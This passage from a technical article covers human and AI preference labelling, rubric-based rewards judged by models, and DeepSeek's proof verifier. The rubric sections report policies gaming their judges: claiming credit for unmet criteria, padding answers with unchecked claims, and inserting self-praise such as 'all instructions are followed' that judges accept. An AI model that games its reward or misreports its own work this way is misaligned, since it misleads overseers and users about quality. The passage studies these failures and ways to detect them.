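Here $a$ is the judge's label, $q$ is the share of pairs that people label, and $z$ is 1 if a person labelled this pair and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge's label is 0.48 for every pair in a group of similar pairs, and people label a tenth of them. The corrected label stays at 0.48 for the other nine-tenths. It becomes 5.68 where a person chose the first response and −4.32 where a person chose the second. If people choose the first response 55% of the time, the corrected labels across the whole group average 0.55, which matches people's choices. But the whole correction falls on a tenth of the pairs, and training on labels this extreme can be unstable.

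*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) presents methods for combining many biased AI labels with a few accurate human ones. The aim is for training to recover human preferences with a mathematical guarantee. One method, Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO), directly estimates the probability that people prefer one response to another, without assuming a reward model. The Bradley-Terry model assumes a reward model, so it cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

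Corrections like these depend on two conditions that a developer should check. The human labels have to be right on average, since any error annotators share becomes part of the target. The pairs people label also have to represent the rest, or the developer has to know each pair's probability of being sent to a person. If people label only English prompts, their labels don't show how the judge errs in Korean.

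*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that estimating a judge's bias from its own labels and subtracting it doesn't work for most biases, although it would be cheaper. Suppose a judge picks the longer response 60% of the time. Longer responses may be better, or the judge may favour length, and both explanations fit its labels equally well, however many there are. A statistical model that seems to measure the bias only returns the assumption it started with. Position bias is an exception, because swapping the two responses reveals it.

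### Using human labels to guide AI labels

The Skywork team used a small set of human labels to clean up the labels on 40 million existing preference pairs. The pairs came from more than 40 public sources, nearly all with prompts or responses written by language models. Pooling datasets without cleaning them did not help. A reward model trained on all the popular public datasets together averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, while one trained on the best single dataset averaged 69.4.

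The first stage covered about a million pairs. Language models described each pair, noting the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed, and how to judge it. Annotators checked these descriptions for a small set of pairs and labelled the pairs, with help from search engines and language models. The team then went through eight rounds of the same steps:

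1. Train a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and test it on the human-labelled ones.
2. Search the unchecked pairs for ones similar to those that the reward model got wrong or was unsure about. Each mistake brought in up to eight similar pairs, while a correct prediction made with 90% confidence brought in one.
3. Have several language models vote on the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

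The second stage handled the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. The best reward model from the first stage checked each existing label, and language models judged the pairs where it disagreed with the label. The team also trained a separate reward model on human-verified pairs alone, and used it to filter out labels that conflicted with human judgement. The process kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. People later checked samples and agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had reversed.

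The paper says that people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, under 2% of the final dataset. The true number may be much lower, because the team's weekly output over nine months comes to only about 80,000 to 120,000. At the team's prices, these would have cost between $8,000 and $82,000.

The table compares the resulting reward models with the best earlier open one. The misleading-style column shows accuracy on pairs where the worse response is written more attractively.

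| Reward model | Average of seven benchmarks | Human choices | Correctness | Misleading style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | 73.8 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 54.0 |
| Skywork, 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 59.7 |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 85.8 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 86.5 |
| Skywork, 8 billion, also trained on discarded pairs with labels reversed | 88.6 | 79.8 | 87.2 | 93.5 |
| Vote of the language models used for labelling | 86.0 | 75.7 | 89.6 | Not reported |

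The jump on misleading style is the most relevant to AI bias, because judges tend to overrate style. The labelling models' vote did about as well overall as the main 8-billion-parameter reward model. It was better at correctness and slightly worse at predicting human choices. Much of what the reward model learned may therefore be the labelling models' own knowledge, in a form that takes much less compute to run. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks when trained with the 8-billion-parameter reward model, compared with 34.4 when trained with the team's previous 27-billion-parameter one.

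To see how much the human labels mattered, the team repeated the first stage without them, using an early version of the data.

| Curation after eight rounds | Rejected pairs left out | Rejected pairs reversed and added |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model and language models only | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| With human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The score was 72.2 without curation. Human guidance added 4.8 points when the team left out the rejected pairs, and 8.5 when it reversed their labels and trained on them too. Reversing labels barely helped without human guidance, probably because many of the rejected labels had been right.

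Human judgement explains only part of this. In another test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. Adding the written descriptions raised it to 72.1, and adding search engines and language models raised it to 74.2. Each method used a different subset of the data, which alone could shift scores by up to 0.6 points, so the choice of subset may explain the first gain. Labels from language models alone added just 0.1 points in the first round. The large gains came from people and models working together. The team could not afford to label at scale with the strongest reasoning models of 2025, so it is unclear how much people would add to a current AI judge with the same tools.

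For a developer with $50,000, the team suggests spending half on 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each and half on 500,000 AI labels, guided by human examples, at $0.05 each. The team also counts several million second-stage pairs at $0.01 each, but the first two purchases already use the whole budget.

### Sending likely mistakes to people

The Skywork team used its reward model's mistakes to choose pairs for AI labelling. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used a similar signal to choose pairs for people to label. GPT-4o first labelled every pair, and the team trained a reward model on these labels. The team then ranked the pairs by the gap between the reward model's scores, subtracting the score of the response GPT-4o had rejected from the score of the one it had preferred. A small or negative gap means that the label doesn't fit the general pattern of GPT-4o's choices, which often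 indicates a mistake.

The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative gaps, and people label the pairs just above them. A new reward model then trains on the human labels and the AI labels with large gaps, leaving out some of the uncertain pairs in between. The method repeats each human label several times so that the AI labels do not outweigh the human ones. The process repeats for several rounds on a quarter of the data, and the final reward model labels the rest.

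Xu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a set of chatbot conversations, and TL;DR, a set of summaries. Human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%, and labels for 7% of TL;DR raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Training on the whole relabelled dataset raised accuracy to 91.8% and 89.6%, respectively. Choosing the same number of pairs at random was far less effective, with a gain of only about one point on HH-RLHF, judging by the team's figures.

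That is roughly what we would expect, because if a quarter of the labels are wrong, checking a random 6% of pairs corrects about 1.5% of the dataset. Even perfect targeting would correct only 6% directly, so much of the 15-point gain must have come from automatic reversals and from the reward model applying the human corrections to similar pairs. This also explains why choosing the right pairs was not enough. Without the repetition and filtering, accuracy on HH-RLHF was 75.8% after five rounds of human labels, compared with 87.7% for the full method.

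The team then trained policies on the labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each policy's responses with those of the supervised model it started from.

| Source of labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF did better than human labels alone. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the method filtering out noisy human labels. That is plausible, but another model judged the comparison, and it may share some of GPT-4o's preferences.

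The human labels came from the original datasets, so "asking a person" meant looking up a stored answer. The 91.8% accuracy is also surprisingly high for chatbot preferences, since de Langis and colleagues' new labels for Anthropic data matched the originals only 59% of the time. The labels in this experiment may have been unusually consistent, and a developer whose annotators disagree more would probably need more than 6%.

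### Which pairs people should label

Some of the human labels should go to pairs chosen at random. Methods like RLTHF find mistakes that break the judge's usual pattern but miss those that are part of it. For example, a reward model that has learned a judge's preference for headings gives confident scores to the pairs affected, so they aren't flagged for human review. Xu and colleagues also have people check some of the confident labels, but these checks cover less than 0.1% of the dataset. In a set of 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100 labels. This would be enough to reveal that the judge had misunderstood the task, but probably not to detect a bias that affects 2% of pairs.

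Having people label a random sample of 1,000 pairs would cost about $1,000 at Lambert's lowest price and measure the judge's agreement with people to within about 3 percentage points. The developer should keep these labels separate from those on suspected mistakes, which would understate the judge's overall agreement. If the judge disagrees with people on 600 of 1,000 suspected mistakes, its agreement on that sample is 40%, even if it agrees with them on 75% of all pairs.

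After that, the evidence best supports using human labels for pairs where a reward model contradicts the AI label, because Xu and colleagues compared this method with random selection on two datasets. The Skywork results are consistent with this approach, but that team did not test its selection method against random selection.

The type of question matters too. The Skywork team compared several ways of labelling with its own human-verified labels:

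| Labelling method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

The comparison favours the last two methods, because people made the reference labels with help from language models. People alone scored 6 points higher than models alone on objective questions and 13 points higher on subjective ones. The team also found that models with tools checked mathematics and code more efficiently and reliably than its annotators did. Human time therefore seems better spent on subjective questions, and on specialist ones if the developer can pay for specialists.

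The Skywork team did the opposite and gave its annotators objective, uncontroversial pairs first. Many of the remaining pairs were too ambiguous to label, such as two replies that both asked the user to clarify a vague question. The two findings are compatible, since a subjective pair is worth a person's time only if most people would choose the same response. A single vote is close to a coin toss when 52% of people prefer one response, but when 80% prefer it and the judge picks the other, a few votes correct its error. Miranda and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024) after training a model to decide whether people or a language model should label each pair. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns, rather than on the most extreme ones.

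Lambert knows of no study of the right balance between human and AI labels across a broad range of tasks. He advises developers to start with AI labels and add human ones as their operation grows. Leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, so the best evidence on how to divide the budget may be unpublished.

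## Human-written criteria applied by model judges

Instead of judging responses one at a time, people can write their criteria into a rubric once per task and have a model judge check every training sample against it. The judge can grade the reasoning as well as the result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes some that penalise spurious steps in mathematics that an answer check would accept.

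Using a model judge to apply human-written criteria can save a great deal of human effort. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on 12,519 medical prompts, with 16 responses to each prompt in each of five passes, or about a million responses in total. At roughly 26 criteria per prompt, the judge gave some 26 million verdicts. If a rubric takes half an hour to write, people could write all 12,519 in about 6,300 hours.

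### From criteria to a reward

The judge receives the prompt, one response and the criteria. For each criterion it returns a short explanation and a verdict, $c_k$, which is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Criteria about faults can be phrased positively, such as "avoids misinformation", so that the same formula covers them. Alternatively, the judge can read all the criteria and give one overall rating. The developer then doesn't have to choose exact weights, but can't see how the judge balanced the criteria.

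Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks which painkiller to buy for a headache. Ibuprofen and aspirin increase the risk of bleeding with warfarin, so the main criterion, weighted 4, is that the response recommends paracetamol and rules out the other two. Three more criteria, weighted 2 each, are that the response gives the daily limit for the recommended drug, lists warning signs that need urgent care, and suggests talking to a pharmacist.

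| Response | Weighted score | GRPO advantage | Score if the main criterion is required | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol, meets everything | 1.0 | 1.52 | 1.0 | 1.59 |
| Paracetamol, nothing else | 0.4 | −0.51 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Ibuprofen, meets the other three | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0 | −0.86 |
| "Ask a pharmacist" | 0.2 | −1.18 | 0 | −0.86 |

With the weighted score, training makes the dangerous response more likely and the short correct one less likely. Raising the main weight to 8 would correct the order of those two. But if every response in a group recommended ibuprofen, the main criterion would not distinguish them, and GRPO would reinforce the most thorough of the dangerous answers. Making the main criterion a requirement gives them all zero, so the policy learns nothing from that group. It also gives a harmless non-answer the same score as a harmful answer.

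*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a requirement of this kind, setting the reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, applies the same rule to evaluation, on the grounds that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm even if it is well written.

The strictest version rewards a response only if it meets every criterion. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li et al., 2025) used this rule to train Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, and the model's score on the paper's benchmark rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. With partial credit, it reached only 53.6%. The benchmark favours the strict rule because it also counts only responses that meet every criterion. Even so, partial credit did better on instructions carried over from earlier turns (64.4% against 56.4%). The strict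 rule can also make rewards very rare, as in long agent tasks. A policy that meets each of ten independent criteria 60% of the time earns the reward on only 0.6% of attempts.

### Training on rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) tested rubric rewards on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Language models wrote a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

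The best version had the judge read the rubric and give one overall rating. Models trained this way scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written criteria, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, than models trained on ratings given without a rubric. A single list of generic criteria for all prompts worked less well. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses, so part of that gain may come from learning what this judge accepts. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem, because that test's questions have known answers.

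The team also compared human-written rubrics with model-written ones, training on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others.

| Source of reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

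The human-written rubrics did about as well as the model-written ones that drew on a reference answer. The reference answer added 3.9 points, so the writer's knowledge mattered more than whether the writer was human. If experts supply the reference answers, though, the model-written rubrics still contain their knowledge.

In a related test, removing the pitfall criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models write poor pitfall criteria because writing good ones requires anticipating how a policy will go wrong.

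### How policies exploit rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished two ways a policy can exploit a rubric reward. It can get credit for criteria it hasn't met, or it can meet the criteria while the response gets worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

To measure the first, they trained policies with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models then graded the same responses with the same rubrics. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected. With the weak judge, this rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

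Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge credited a criterion when the response met only part of it. In 35% it treated something unstated as stated, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the exact one. The grading prompt already included the instruction to mark a criterion as met only if all its parts were, so splitting compound criteria into separate ones would probably work better than repeating it.

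A better judge doesn't fix flaws in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91, and responses became 2.8 times as long. In the rubrics the team analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something and only 8.6% was for checking facts or penalising unwanted content, so adding a claim could earn points even if it was false.

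The instructions for judging without a rubric may exaggerate the decline. Under them, a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate response. The correctness scale also counts false claims rather than measuring their share, so a longer response loses points even at the same error rate. A patient who reads more false claims may still be worse off.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge and recorded when policies began to exploit them. In one run, where the judge gave a bonus for self-praise, the policy's HealthBench score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, while the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. Policies exploited the planted bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. A pilot run of 100 steps would have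 missed most of these cases. Policies started sooner when the rewarded habit already tended to appear in good responses.

He et al. found that their policy praised its own responses, though they had not deliberately introduced this behavior. It added lines such as "all instructions are followed", and the judge scored the responses as if these claims were true. They report that adding a criterion against this kind of self-evaluation solved the problem. In *CARE* (2026), violating such a criterion sets the whole reward to zero. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the rubric keeps changing, but this can't supply a missing criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training.

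### Training a model to check proofs

For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek used expert judgement to train the judge itself. It collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, mostly ones that asked for a proof, and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to generally sound ones with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to fatally flawed ones. PAPO's judge uses almost the same scale, but it reads a reference solution, which DeepSeek's judge doesn't have.

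The verifier writes a critique of a proof and then predicts the score that experts gave it. If the experts gave the proof $s$ and the verifier predicts $s'$, the verifier's reward is $1-|s'-s|$, provided that its output follows the required format.

If a proof deserves 0, this reward gives the verifier full marks for predicting 0 even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. The team therefore had experts grade the critiques too, and used those grades to train a meta-verifier, which assesses whether the reported flaws are real and whether they justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade removes the benefit of inventing a flaw. The average grade for critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier gave those grades, so some of the rise may come from critiques that get higher grades without being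 more accurate.

The verifier then served as the reward model for a policy that writes proofs. The policy also has to assess its own proof, and its reward is

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the policy's own score, and $m$ is the grade for the policy's self-assessment. A fatally flawed proof receives a reward of up to 0.24 if the policy reports the flaw and nothing if it presents the proof as complete. A sound proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 1, so the policy still gets more reward for fixing a flaw than for reporting it.

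As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and took people longer to find. The team first gave its human graders several of the verifier's critiques to work from, then automated the grading. The automatic procedure generates many critiques of each proof and has the meta-verifier check every reported flaw several times. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the critiques with the lowest score, that score becomes the label. If it confirms none of the reported flaws, the proof gets a score of 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to an expert.

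Repetition makes this effective because if one critique has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, 16 independent critiques have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced all human grading, and the team reports that the labels agreed well with expert judgement. A proof would still get a perfect label if the verifier never noticed its flaws.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so errors shared by the policy and the verifier could not inflate the results. The results reflect a compute-intensive search as well as the training. The model began with 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 critiques of each, then refined the best proofs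 for up to 16 rounds.

### Why proofs suit this method better than advice

A reader can usually find the flaw in a proof from the text alone, and the meta-verifier can help because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. A single fatal error also invalidates the whole proof, so extra material can't make up for it and gives the policy more chances to make another. Under the medical rubrics, by contrast, extra material mostly earned points.

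Grading advice depends more on facts outside the text than grading proofs does. A judge can't tell from a response alone whether a recommended dose is right, and whether an omission matters depends on who is asking. Doctors may also reasonably differ over how much to say. Proofs have a milder version of this problem, because mathematicians can disagree about how much detail a proof may omit, and the 0.5 grade depends partly on which convention is used.

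One set of criteria also covers every proof, so each expert score helps train the same verifier, but advice usually needs new criteria for each question. Some parts of advice, such as the warning about warfarin and ibuprofen, resemble a proof and are good candidates for requirements.

### What people still supply

Models are closest to taking over the calibration of judges, which means making sure that judges' verdicts match those of experts. He et al. trained a judge on human verdicts and raised its agreement with people, measured by F1, from 0.515 to 0.728, but o3-mini scored 0.723 without that training. Mahmoud et al. found that GPT-OSS-120B and the three frontier models agreed with medical and science experts about as much as experts agree with one another in comparable work. A developer still needs some expert verdicts to check whether this holds for a new task.

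Writing the criteria is harder for models. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between two responses with no rubric, with a rubric the judge had written, and with a human-written rubric. The people who wrote the rubrics saw only the instruction, not the responses.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
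| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

One question was about what the savings on 120,000 would be after 30 years, but it gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured a response that made up a rate of 3%. Generating more rubrics did not help.

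The team selected difficult pairs, and in many of them the worse response looked better, so the gap on ordinary pairs is probably smaller. In Gunjal and colleagues' training runs, model-written rubrics trailed human-written ones by only 2.8 points without reference answers, and did not trail when reference answers were included.

People may not need to write each rubric from scratch. In *C2* (2026), a Qwen3 judge was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with good rubrics it had written itself, and 49.3% with poor ones. Reviewing a model's drafts could therefore provide much of the benefit, if the reviewer can tell which are good. Training on expert rubrics can also improve the drafts. He et al. fine-tuned a model on thousands of them, and the F1 score for the match between its criteria and the experts' rose from 0.639 to 0.790.

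There is less evidence that models can choose the tasks. He and colleagues used only training prompts written by people, and DeepSeek took its problems from human contests. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe systems that generate their own tasks and adjust the difficulty as the policy improves. They warn that such tasks are useful only if they stay varied, solvable and relevant, and they still expect people to set the objectives and safety constraints.

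Models can do part of the auditing. Mahmoud and colleagues devised a check that needs no outside judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in view, and the check measures how likely it would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. This measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier models' scores in all four main runs, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. It can't reveal a bad rubric, because it treats following the rubric as the goal. In the medical run with the strong judge, the measure kept improving to the end, although the frontier models preferred the starting model when they judged without the rubric. The frontier models detected the problem because people had told them to look for padding and false claims.
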